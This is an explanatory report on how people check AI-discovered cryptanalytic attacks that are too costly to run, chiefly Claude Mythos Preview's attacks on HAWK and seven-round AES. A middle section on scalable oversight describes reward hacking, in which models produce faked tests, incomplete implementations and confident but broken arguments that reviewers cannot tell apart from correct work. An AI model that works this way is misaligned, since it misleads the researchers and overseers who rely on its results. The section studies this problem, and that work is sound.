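# Verifying AI-generated research claims when full confirmation is too expensive

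## Why some research results cost too much to confirm

Verifying a research claim means establishing that it holds without relying on the word of whoever found it. A physicist repeats the experiment, a mathematician reads the proof line by line, and a programmer runs the code. Each of these takes work, but usually much less than finding the result did. But AI systems now produce results in mathematics, computer science and cryptography in hours or days, and people can need weeks to decide whether one of those results is right. For some results, the only test that would settle the question is too expensive for anyone to run.

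When full confirmation, meaning direct proof that a result holds as claimed, is impractical, people have to judge the result on partial evidence. Cryptanalysts, who study attacks on ciphers, have done this for decades. Many published attacks would take thousands or millions of years to run, and cryptanalysts still have to decide which ones would work.

### Ciphers, keys and attacks

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones). AES is the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies it in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). AES is a block cipher, which means it works on blocks of a fixed size, in this case 128 bits. Each key determines one fixed way of turning every possible block into another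 block. Keys can be 128, 192 or 256 bits long, and AES-128 is AES with a 128-bit key.

AES scrambles data by repeating a set of steps called a round. Each round swaps every byte for another using a lookup table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four, and blends in material from the key. AES-128 has 10 rounds, and the versions with longer keys have 12 and 14. Because the full cipher resists every published attack, researchers practise on reduced-round ciphers, which leave out some of the rounds. An attack on 7 rounds of AES-128 shows cryptanalysts how much of the 10-round design is safety margin, without endangering anyone's data.

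In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. Nobody without the private key should be able to forge a signature. Web browsers rely on such schemes to check that they have reached the real website and not an impostor's.

A key-recovery attack is a procedure for working out a secret key. Brute force means trying every key in turn, up to 2^128 of them for AES-128. Cryptanalysts count any procedure that needs less work than this as an attack, however impractical. Nasr and Carlini report in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the best attacks on the full cipher in the ordinary setting, where the attacker faces a single unknown key, beat brute force by only about two bits, a factor of roughly four.

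### Reading the cost of an attack

"Two bits" there means a factor of four. In measures of work or security, n bits means 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. Ten bits make a factor of 1,024, or about a thousand, so 2^20 is about a million, 2^30 about a billion, and 2^40 about a trillion. Two attacks can be compared by subtracting their exponents. Although 2^99 and 2^89 look close, they differ by ten bits, so an attack that takes 2^99 operations needs about a thousand times as much work as one that takes 2^89.

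Cryptanalysts measure the resources an attack needs in data, time and memory. Data is the number of messages the attacker must see in encrypted form. Time is the number of operations, which for attacks on AES usually means the equivalent number of AES encryptions. Memory is the amount of storage. In many AES attacks the data are chosen plaintexts, meaning that the attacker can pick any inputs and see their encryptions under the unknown key. For instance, the seven-round attack that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in 2013 takes 2^105 chosen plaintexts, 2^99 time and 2^90 blocks of memory, according to Nasr and Carlini's summary. The attacker can often reduce one quantity by increasing another, for example by storing intermediate results in a large table to avoid recomputing them, so a claim that one of the three has fallen means little without figures for the other two.

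Nasr and Carlini say their seven-round attack would take roughly 2^89 operations. The fastest supercomputer on the public TOP500 ranking in November 2026, LineShine, performed about 2.2 quintillion calculations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). If one operation were one such calculation, LineShine would need about nine years to complete the attack.

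But each operation here is a whole AES encryption. Nasr and Carlini timed one at 5.63 processor cycles on a chip with built-in AES instructions. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles a second, according to TOP500 (2026), so if its cores matched that timing, the machine would manage about 3.8 quadrillion encryptions a second. At that rate, the same number of operations would take about 5,200 years instead of nine. Without the built-in instructions, an encryption took 195.7 cycles, which would raise the total to about 180,000 years.

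| AES encryptions | In ordinary figures | Time on LineShine at 3.8 quadrillion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 2^64 | 18 quintillion | 81 minutes |
| 2^80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10 years |
| 2^89 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 5,200 years |
| 2^105 | 4.1 × 10^31 | 340 million years |
| 2^128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.8 quadrillion years |

The data and memory requirements are even bigger obstacles than the running time. Somebody would first have to encrypt the 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and the table of about 2^89 blocks, at 16 bytes a block, would fill about ten billion exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Faster computers would therefore not help much in confirming a claim like this.

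### Finding and confirming

Confirming a result can take more or less work than finding it. A key recovered by an attack on a cipher is easy to confirm. The checker takes a message whose encryption is already known, encrypts it under the proposed key and compares the two. A given wrong key has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of producing the right 128-bit block, but there are 2^128 possible keys, so a careful checker also tries a second message, which settles it. The test takes a fraction of a second, and the checker doesn't need to understand the attack or trust whoever devised it. A mathematical counterexample is often just as easy to check, because anyone can put the numbers in and see whether the claim fails.

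An attack is easier to check when it is practical to run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack by the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs on a desktop computer, so the researchers can pick a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. This is called an end-to-end run because it carries out every stage from input data to recovered key. At the time of writing, Anthropic still didn't know exactly how much data the attack needs or why some keys are harder to recover than others. Recovering one key shows that the attack worked on that key, but measuring its success rate and the average resources it needs takes many runs.

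A claimed speed-up of an attack that nobody will ever run can't be checked by running the attack. The claim is that the procedure would find the right key with a certain probability, within a certain number of operations. Either part can be wrong even if the other is right. The procedure may miss the key, for example because one step discards the correct guess along with the wrong ones. Or it may find the key but need far more operations than estimated, because some step has to run more often than its designer assumed. A speed-up is also harder to confirm because it compares the new attack with an older one that nobody has run either, and the comparison is fair only if operations are counted the same way for both.

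Confirming a result can take much longer than finding it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took one week to discover the seven-round AES attack and that two researchers then took nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the model spent tens of hours on the core idea and that they spent hundreds of hours validating it. This took so long partly because neither is a specialist in cryptography and they had to learn a good deal of it along the way. But Anthropic also reports that the same kind of team verified a different attack, on the signature scheme HAWK, much more easily because that attack can be run from end to end.

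### Kinds of partial evidence

When nobody can do the end-to-end run, checkers rely on evidence about parts of the claim or about similar claims at a smaller scale. Seven kinds of evidence are common.

- A scaled-down experiment runs the whole method on a smaller or weaker version of the system. It leaves unproved that the method behaves the same way at full size, where events too rare to matter in the small version may start to matter.
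- A component test runs one part of the method at full size and leaves the other parts out. It leaves unproved that the parts work together, and of course that the missing ones work at all.
- In a planted-key test the checker knows the secret key and uses it to skip the stages that are too expensive to run. The test leaves unproved that an attacker without the key could get through the skipped stages at the stated cost.
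- A formal proof is a proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. It leaves unproved that the theorem is the claim people care about, and that its assumptions hold for the real system.
- A cost model is a set of rules for counting the work of an attack that nobody has run. It leaves unproved that a real machine would pay the prices in the model, as the jump from nine years to 5,200 illustrates.
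- Expert reading means that people who know the field go through the argument. It leaves unproved whatever the readers took on trust or were too tired to notice.
- Independent rediscovery means that someone else reaches the same result without having seen it. It leaves unproved that the two finders did not share a mistake, which is a live worry when both are AI models that learned from much the same papers.

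Most attacks also rely on a heuristic assumption, a statement that the analysis uses without proof. Usually it is that wrong keys give random-looking outputs. The amount of work an attack takes can depend on this assumption. Suppose an attack tries 2^40 guesses, and a wrong guess passes the filter by accident with probability 2^-50. The expected number of false alarms is 2^40 × 2^-50 = 2^-10, or about one in a thousand runs, so the attacker can ignore them. Now suppose a hidden regularity in the cipher raises that probability to 2^-30. The same attack then yields about a thousand false alarms, and each needs further work to rule out. In a large attack whose follow-up check takes a lot of computation, this kind of error could cancel the attack's whole advantage.

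A checker also cannot simply measure the rate, because an event of probability 2^-50 takes about 2^50 trials on average to appear once. A test with a billion trials (about 2^30) cannot distinguish a rate of 2^-50 from one of 2^-40, since the event will almost certainly not appear in either case. Experiments can catch a gross failure of randomness, but estimating the rates of such rare events also requires theory or extrapolation.

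The number of tests matters less than what they leave untested. Ten planted-key tests that all skip the same stage leave that stage as doubtful as one test would. A scaled-down experiment that builds a small table in full complements a planted-key test that skips building a large one.

### When the overseer knows less than the system

The problems described so far apply to checking anyone's research. Research by AI adds problems of its own, which are studied in a field called scalable oversight. This field develops methods that let a limited overseer judge work that the overseer could not fully check or produce alone. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI model that people have better reason to trust.

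Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who asked how to align AI models during training with only limited human oversight. Later definitions put more emphasis on the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as a protocol that lets a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as reliable supervision of systems that may be more capable than their evaluator. Lack of time and lack of knowledge are different problems, but they often occur together. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervision breaks down when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

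A model trained on most of a field's literature can easily combine results that no single reviewer knows. The reviewer then needs a good deal of study to tell whether a surprising step is right, and may end up asking the model, or another model, to explain it. Nasr and Carlini designed the numerical checks of their attack themselves but had a language model carry out the experiments. This was sensible, but it means that part of the evidence came through a system of the same general kind as the one under test.

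Training adds another reason for suspicion. Developers train models partly by reinforcement, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The grader can only score what it can detect. If a correct argument and a convincing but broken one get the same score, training encourages both, and the broken one may well be easier to produce. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. Bodkin and colleagues list incomplete implementations and faked tests among its forms. None of this requires intent to deceive. A model may have picked up habits that score well, such as a confident tone and a tidy table of results, and keep them even when the result is wrong.

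Several methods are meant to restore the overseer's ability to judge AI work. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, models that have learned from human judgements help to evaluate other models. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution. They suit mathematics better than open-ended work because a single mathematical step often has a checkable answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank the three methods for agents in practical use. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

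Organisations can already do spot checks cheaply, examining a sample of the results or steps instead of all of them. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that spot-check people's understanding. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the staff responsible for it, who must explain it without help from an AI model. Spot checks are good at exposing a fault that runs through much of the work, but they are poor at finding a single bad step in a long argument. One such step can be enough to invalidate a proof or make an attack fail.

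### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who judges a claim on partial evidence can accept a false result or reject a true one. In cryptography, accepting an attack that does not work may lead designers to abandon a sound cipher and other researchers to spend months building on the faulty method. If a working attack is rejected, a weak scheme may enter a standard and then products.

A stricter test accepts fewer false claims but usually rejects more true ones. Suppose AI systems put forward 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and a quick check passes 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It accepts 95 true claims and 90 false ones, so nearly half of the accepted claims are false, even though the check seems accurate. A stricter check that passes 70% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones accepts 70 true claims and only 9 false ones, but it rejects 30 true claims, compared with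 5 for the quick check.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is 9.5 for the quick check and 70 for the harder one. A test that a false claim would pass just as easily as a true one has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence, however long it took to run. Training on graded answers seriously weakens ordinary review because it brings the ratio for polish and fluency down towards 1. These used to be weak signs of care, but a system trained this way produces them for right and wrong results alike.

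Wrongly rejecting a result gets less attention than it should, perhaps because the mistake is seldom discovered. It nearly happened within the AI system during the work on HAWK. Anthropic ran several copies of the model in parallel, and two of them investigated the idea that became the attack. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other kept working on it.

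## The HAWK attack, which could be run at its smallest size

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to stay secure even against a large quantum computer, which could break most signature schemes in use today. The cryptographer Léo Ducas and three colleagues published it in 2022, and in May 2026 it reached the third round of a NIST contest to choose additional signature standards. It signs quickly, and its signatures are only 555 bytes. According to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST had already chosen.

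On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had worked out with little human help. Finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the contest the next day.

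HAWK's designers proposed two sizes, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, for real use and published a weaker one, HAWK-256, as a target for cryptanalysts. The attack recovers a HAWK-256 key in an afternoon. Nobody can run it on the two larger sizes, so claims about its effect on them rest on proofs and estimates.

### A symmetry in the lattice

HAWK is built on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The private and public keys describe the same grid, but the private key is a more convenient description that is hard to work out from the public one. A symmetry of a lattice is a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself, as squared paper does after a quarter turn. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that anyone who knew a symmetry of HAWK's lattice beyond the obvious ones could recover the private key by solving a problem in a lattice of about half the dimension.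 Nobody knew of such a symmetry at the time, so HAWK's security was unaffected. Mythos Preview later found one that comes from the number system used to construct HAWK, so every HAWK key has it.

### Recovering HAWK-256 keys

In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis recovered a working private key for each of two HAWK-256 public keys made with the designers' own key generator. They attacked one of the keys twice and recovered two different private keys, both of which worked. The attack's expected running time is about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

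Finally, the program signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with the designers' reference software. The recovered key differs from the original, but a forger only needs signatures that pass the check. A faulty attack would have practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so a single success shows that HAWK-256 keys can be recovered this way.

Straznickas and Weis report that every attempt succeeded, but they describe only three runs at this size, too few to show how often the attack works. If the attack worked on just 40% of keys, three successes in a row would happen about 6% of the time. They also tested the program on smaller, artificial versions of HAWK, where recovering a key took from under a second to nine minutes.

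The figures for the computational work needed to attack HAWK-256 need more care than the recovery itself. Anthropic says experts had expected a full key recovery to take 2^64 work and Mythos Preview demonstrated 2^38. Ivezic (2026) points out in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* that this pair is missing from the paper's main table of work estimates. In that table, the work falls from 2^62 to 2^38 under one cost model and from 2^74 to 2^52 under another. Both pairs are for a single run of the attack's most computationally demanding step.

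The figure of 2^38 operations is an estimate from the formula 2^(0.292 × d), not a count taken on the server. Here d, the dimension of the lattice that the attacker has to search, is 129. If each of the server's 96 cores ran at two billion cycles a second, the whole job took about 2^51 cycles, roughly 8,000 times the estimate. The formula keeps only the fastest-growing part of the cost, so it is useful for comparing two attacks but a poor guide to how long either would take.

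### The mathematical argument

The slowest step is a search for the shortest nonzero vector of a lattice, the grid point closest to the origin other than the origin itself. The search time grows exponentially with the dimension. Straznickas and Weis prove that, for every HAWK size, an attacker can recover the key with a modest number of these searches in dimension at most n/2 + 1, where n is the number in the size's name. This limit is 257 for HAWK-512 and 513 for HAWK-1024. The designers had based their security estimates on searches in dimensions 452 and 940.

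The small-scale result is much more informative about the larger sizes than a scaled-down experiment usually is, because the proof relies on no heuristic assumption and the theorem covers those sizes too. If the proof is right, the symmetry can't disappear as HAWK gets bigger, and the only open question is how much computation the searches need.

The program that recovered the keys replaces the theorem's proven search procedure with faster methods that aren't guaranteed to succeed, and it takes two shortcuts when it rebuilds the key. The recoveries therefore support what the program and the proof share, mainly the symmetry and the way a key follows from it. They don't test the proven limit on the number of searches, which the estimates for the larger sizes use. A separate script confirms the paper's statements about the lattice exactly, including the number of shortest vectors, but only for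 random keys at sizes up to n = 32.

### Estimating the cost at the standard sizes

The running times at smaller sizes do not give a reliable estimate for HAWK-512. On one core, the program took 0.7 seconds at n = 16, 1.4 seconds at n = 32, 19 seconds at n = 64 and 8.6 minutes at n = 128. Successive doublings of n therefore multiplied the time by about 2, 14 and 27. The next doubling, to HAWK-256, multiplied the total core time by about 2,500, partly because the program needs a heavier search method from that size on.

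Straznickas and Weis instead estimate the work with the same model that HAWK's designers had used, which counts gates, or elementary logical operations on bits. For HAWK-512, they estimate that one search in dimension 257 takes 2^86 gates. The proof allows at most about 2^22 searches, so the total is at most about 2^108 gates. The designers had estimated 2^141 gates for one search in the old attack and multiplied by 512, or 2^9, to get 2^150.

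The true gap is probably wider than the 42 bits between 150 and 108, because the designers multiplied by the smallest number of searches an attacker might need, while Straznickas and Weis multiplied by the largest number their theorem allows. Neither figure includes the work of reading and writing memory, which is heavy in this kind of search. Including it would raise both figures, but probably the older one by more, because searches in higher dimensions have to store more vectors.

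A more speculative estimate is lower, because in practice attackers often find an unusually short vector with less effort than any theorem guarantees. In an appendix, Straznickas and Weis apply a standard rule of thumb for this and get 205 for HAWK-512 instead of 257. One search then takes about 2^72 gates, and the designers' multiplier of 2^9 brings the total to about 2^81. An error of 10 in the 205 would shift the result by only about 2.4 bits. But researchers have compared the rule with simulations only for HAWK's original lattice, and the attack uses a different one. Straznickas and Weis say that simulating the new lattice would be the proper test.

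| Size | Purpose | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target | 2^64 | 2^38 | Two |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2^150 | At most 2^108, speculatively 2^81 | None |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2^288 | At most 2^182, speculatively 2^147 | None |

The HAWK-256 row uses Anthropic's figures, and the other two rows count gates, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

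The most quoted summary of the result has a similar mismatch. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, writes that HAWK-512 falls from a 128-bit target to at most 108 bits, and speculatively to 81. The target means that breaking HAWK-512 should be as hard as trying all 2^128 keys of AES-128. Each try is a whole encryption, which takes thousands of gates, while the 108 and 81 figures count single gates. HAWK-512 therefore misses its target by more than the 20 bits the summary suggests.

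The difference between 108 and 81 is a factor of about 130 million, but attacking HAWK-512 is impractical either way. Under the rule of thumb behind the lower figure, breaking HAWK-512 takes about 2^30 times as much work as breaking HAWK-256. If that ratio held for running times, and memory were not a constraint, the server that recovers a HAWK-256 key in under four hours would need about 450,000 years to recover a HAWK-512 key. A million such servers would need about five months. Few attackers could afford that, but the security margin is far too small for a standard that people expect to rely on for decades.

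### "Key strength in half"

Anthropic announced that the attack effectively cuts HAWK's key strength in half. This means that the attack roughly halves the exponent in the amount of work needed to break a key, not the work itself. For HAWK-512, the work falls from 2^150 to 2^108, a reduction by a factor of about four trillion.

"Half" overstates the drop even when applied to exponents. For HAWK-256, the drop from 64 to 38 bits is 41%. The proven bound is 28% below the old estimate for HAWK-512 and 37% below it for HAWK-1024. Only the speculative figures come close to half. "Half" better describes the change in the search dimension, since the new dimension is about half of n and the designers' dimension approaches n as HAWK gets larger.

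Some press coverage claimed much more than this. The Hacker News article's web address contains the words "claude ai just cracked post quantum", though the article itself reports that both standard sizes remain impractical to attack. Ivezic complains that coverage both overstated and understated the result. Some outlets reported that AI had broken post-quantum encryption, but HAWK is a signature scheme that nobody had deployed. Others said that AI had found only implementation flaws, meaning mistakes in particular programs, but the weakness is in HAWK's design and no software patch could remove it.

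### Checks by people outside Anthropic

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, several weeks before publishing it. According to Straznickas and Weis, Thomas Pornin and the other designers reviewed it and helped work out which parts to credit to earlier research. The designers had the knowledge to find a mistake and a strong reason to look for one. When they withdrew HAWK on 29 July, they confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the problem an attacker has to solve.

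Events moved much faster once Anthropic announced the attack on NIST's mailing list. The cryptographer Daniel Apon replied that he had independently confirmed the result. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic assessments, puts his reply about five hours after the announcement and the withdrawal about 17 hours after it. The company warns that the 17 hours should not be taken as the time needed to evaluate the attack, because the designers had known about it since June.

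Little of the attack was new, so the reviewers could concentrate on the new step and how it fitted with results they trusted. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that, in hindsight, only one modest step was missing from the attack he and Pulles had been working towards. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Pulles is one of HAWK's designers, and Saarinen notes that the team already knew most of the ingredients.

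Nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction of the full HAWK-256 run. The Hacker News looked for one on 29 July and found none, and could not tell whether the designers had run the program or only read the proof. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey from October, still cites only Straznickas and Weis for the key recovery. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026), also from October, cites their theorem without objection, but the citation doesn't show that anyone checked the theorem.

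Closing this gap would take little effort. Anthropic has published the program, which can also generate and attack fresh HAWK-256 keys. A sceptic could make a key pair elsewhere, give the program only the public key and check the result a few hours later. Until somebody reports doing so, the evidence for the run comes only from Anthropic. The evidence for the mathematics also comes from HAWK's designers, whose scheme the attack damaged.

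Other researchers found weaker attacks on HAWK by different routes. Hengyi Luo told the NIST forum about one that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced with minimal human guidance, according to Ivezic. The draft is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. The attack needs searches in dimension 385 for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for Mythos Preview's. On 30 July, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) described an attack that also reaches dimension 385, by yet another route.

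These two results make Anthropic's attack easier to believe, but they don't confirm it, since both could be right even if the argument for dimension 257 had a flaw. By the end of July, two other teams had reported a large weakness in HAWK's lattice, so a cautious reader had less reason than at the start of the month to doubt that years of expert review could have missed one.

The designers withdrew HAWK because they judged that restoring its security, for example by doubling its parameters, would make it uncompetitive, not because anyone could break the standard sizes. Ducas told Leiden University that the team had pushed the design towards maximum efficiency and gone "one step too far". The withdrawal is good evidence that the designers accepted the attack, but little evidence about whether the true figure for HAWK-512 is nearer to 108 bits or 81.

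### The agent that said no

The attack could easily have been abandoned before anyone outside Anthropic saw it. Two worker agents looked into the key idea, and one rejected it, a decision Anthropic calls premature. The agents kept exchanging messages until they agreed that the attack worked. Both were working on the same problem inside the same system, so whether the idea survived may have depended largely on chance.

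Suppose one agent wrongly rejects a good idea half the time. If a second agent's errors are independent, and one vote in favour is enough to continue, the pair loses only a quarter of the good ideas. (Agents that run on the same model probably share some blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller.) But more bad ideas survive too. For HAWK this hardly mattered, because a bad idea would have failed as soon as the agents tried to recover a key with it. When nobody can run the attack, as with seven-round AES, each surviving bad idea may take people weeks to check. That is a reason to reject ideas early, although when a good idea is lost this way, usually nobody notices.

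### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic also reports attacks on two reduced-round ciphers in its announcement, in much less detail. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 (about a billion) plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though later in the announcement Anthropic says that recovering a key takes a few hours. Anthropic also reports a practical key-recovery attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher that competed with AES to become the US standard. Earlier attacks on that version needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions.

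If these claims were based only on estimates of the computation required, improvements this large would suggest a mistake in the estimates. Anthropic says it is "much more confident" in the LEA attack than it would otherwise be because the attack runs from end to end. Running it recovers the correct key, which a hidden error in the theory could not produce.

But an end-to-end run convinces only people who can repeat or watch it. In July Anthropic said it planned to publish the full LEA results after more investigation, and Ivezic noted at the time that no papers on LEA or Serpent had come out. In the NIST forum Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target. The HAWK attack came with a working demonstration that anyone can download, but outsiders had only Anthropic's word that the LEA and Serpent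 attacks had recovered any keys.

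## The seven-round AES attack, which cannot be run

On the day it announced the HAWK attack, Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview's attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. The new attack improves the 2013 attack by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, which tries all 256 values of one byte of key material in its innermost loop. Nasr and Carlini report that the model found a fingerprint, a short summary of the data, that does not depend on that byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess it there. Allowing for the extra work of computing the fingerprint, the estimated speed-up is 200 to 800 times.

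Nobody can run either the old attack or the new one. Nasr and Carlini tested parts of the new attack at full size and the whole attack on a tiny cipher, and they proved one related theorem in Lean.

### How the attack finds a key

The attacker looks for a match between two calculations. Before collecting any data, the attacker builds a table of the ways the cipher's four middle rounds can behave. Each entry lists the first byte of the output for each of 256 inputs to these rounds that differ only in their first byte. A random process could produce any of 2^2048 such lists. Four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them, and about 2^88 are possible for the rare pairs of messages the attack uses.

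The attacker then collects encrypted messages, guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, and undoes those rounds. This gives another list, which the attacker looks up in the table. The list should be in the table if the guess is right, and should almost never be there if the guess is wrong.

In the 2013 attack, the attacker has to guess a byte that lies just one S-box before the point where they can compare the lists. The S-box is the lookup table AES uses to replace each byte. It takes the reciprocal of the byte in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a fixed linear scrambling. Because of this rule, the unknown byte has a regular effect on the whole list. After some algebra, the values on one side are the values on the other side, all multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. A fingerprint that ignores multiplication and shifts is therefore the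 same on both sides. Nasr and Carlini call this a Möbius bridge, after a type of transformation in geometry.

The paper describes two fingerprints with this property. The 12-byte ratio fingerprint adds up powers of the values and divides the sums so that the unknown numbers cancel. The 32-byte canonical fingerprint shifts and rescales the list into a standard form, then records which values occur an odd number of times. The final attack stores only 13 of these 32 bytes to save memory.

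### How rare an accidental match has to be

Nasr and Carlini prove with ordinary algebra that the right guess produces a match, and they say they are extremely confident in the proof. Showing that wrong guesses rarely match is much harder.

The attack compares about 2^88 guesses with about 2^88 table entries, or about 2^176 pairs. A fingerprint has *n* effective bits if two unrelated lists share it with probability 2^-n. With 96 effective bits, about 2^80 pairs match by chance. The attacker can reject each false match by rebuilding the full list behind the table entry. Nasr and Carlini estimate that this takes about 2^84 encryptions in total, well below the 2^89 or more that the main search takes.

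Each effective bit that the fingerprint loses doubles the number of false matches. At about 91 effective bits, rejecting them takes as much work as the main search, so the attack needs at least that many. With that many bits, a false match is too rare for any experiment to observe directly.

### Three billion random lists

To measure the effective bits, Nasr and Carlini generated 3 billion lists of random bytes and computed the ratio fingerprint of each. They then counted how many of the roughly 2^62 pairs of fingerprints agreed in the first byte, in the first two bytes, and so on.

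The counts matched those expected from independent random bytes at every length from one byte to seven, with no deviation above 1.1 standard errors. But only 64 pairs agreed in all seven bytes, and fewer than one pair would be expected to agree in eight bytes. The figure of 95.9 effective bits for all 12 bytes is therefore extrapolated from the first seven.

They repeated the measurement on the canonical fingerprint. Its bytes are slightly uneven, so each contributes about 7.79 effective bits instead of 8. The total again grew steadily over the range they could measure, and extrapolating to 13 bytes gives about 101 bits. Each extra byte takes about 15 times as many lists, so measuring further quickly becomes impractical. Measuring all 13 bytes with the same precision would take about 3 × 10^16 lists.

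These lists came from a random number generator, not from AES. The result applies to the attack only if wrong guesses also produce lists that look random, which is the usual heuristic assumption in this kind of analysis.

### The fingerprint that fell short

Measurement also exposed a weakness in one version of the ratio fingerprint. The fingerprint needs two versions because zero has no reciprocal. The S-box treats the reciprocal of zero as zero, and the algebra fails wherever this exception occurs in a list. If it occurs an odd number of times, as it does for about half of all correct guesses, the plain fingerprint doesn't match. To catch these cases, the attack computes a second fingerprint after adding an extra zero to the list.

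The paper's estimate of false matches assumes that any 12-byte fingerprint provides about 96 bits, but Nasr and Carlini measured far fewer for the added-zero version.

| Bytes compared | Effective bits if the bytes were independent | Effective bits measured with the added zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| 2 | 15.99 | 15.01 |
| 3 | 23.98 | 20.84 |
| 6 | 47.97 | 44.75 |
| 7 | 55.96 | 45.02 |
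| 8 | 63.95 | 53.03 |

The fingerprint's seventh byte adds almost no information, because the first six nearly determine it. That measurement rests on about 130,000 coincidences, too many for it to be a fluke. The dependence arises because five of the sums share a common factor when a list has an even number of values, so the ratios that use those sums are no longer independent. Nobody has measured whether the last four bytes lose anything more. If they don't, the fingerprint has about 85 effective bits, but the attack needs about 91.

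At 85 bits there would be about 2^91 false matches, and rejecting them would take nearly 2^95 encryptions. The attack would still beat the 2013 version's 2^99, but by a factor of less than 20. Nasr and Carlini cite the defect as one reason for using the canonical fingerprint in the final attack and in both key-recovery tests.

The argument for 96 bits shows some care, since it counts how many independent quantities can exist and avoids the obvious duplicates. The mistake is in a version of the fingerprint that exists only to handle an exception, where readers tend to pay less attention. It took a measurement to show that there was something to explain, after which the shared factor was easy to see.

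The test also had to cover enough bytes. If it had stopped at six, it would have found a loss of about 3 bits, and the remaining 93 would have looked safe. The canonical fingerprint could have a similar undetected loss, because this kind of test can't reach the last six of its 13 bytes. By extrapolation, it has about 10 bits more than the attack needs, but the ratio fingerprint lost 11. The canonical fingerprint doesn't use those ratios, so it has no obvious equivalent of that defect. However, a different dependence of similar size in the unmeasured bytes would use up the whole margin.

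### Trying every value of four key bytes

Nasr and Carlini tested how wrong guesses behave in AES itself by fixing one random AES-128 key and trying all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) values of four bytes of the last round's key. They compared the ratio fingerprint from each guess with the one table entry for the true key. Only the correct guess matched.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a fingerprint with only 40 effective bits would almost always give the same result. The near misses are more informative. For each wrong guess, Nasr and Carlini counted how many of the fingerprint's 12 bytes agreed. About 4.1 billion wrong guesses agreed in none. Three agreed in five bytes, close to the average of 3.07 guesses expected if the bytes were independent and random, and none agreed in more. The counts in between also matched the prediction. Even among the 1,020 guesses with only one wrong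 key byte, every guess differed in at least 11 of the 12 bytes.

They ran the same test on the canonical fingerprint with a fresh key. Again only the correct guess matched, and the closest wrong guesses agreed in five of the 13 bytes. They based the prediction for this run on each byte's measured match rate, so the run tests whether the bytes match independently, not how often each one matches.

Each run used a single key, and only the guess at the output end of the cipher was ever wrong. In the real attack, the guess at the input end and the pair of messages are usually wrong too. The test also can't detect a dependence that involves more than five or six bytes at once, such as the defect in the ratio fingerprint, where six bytes nearly determine a seventh.

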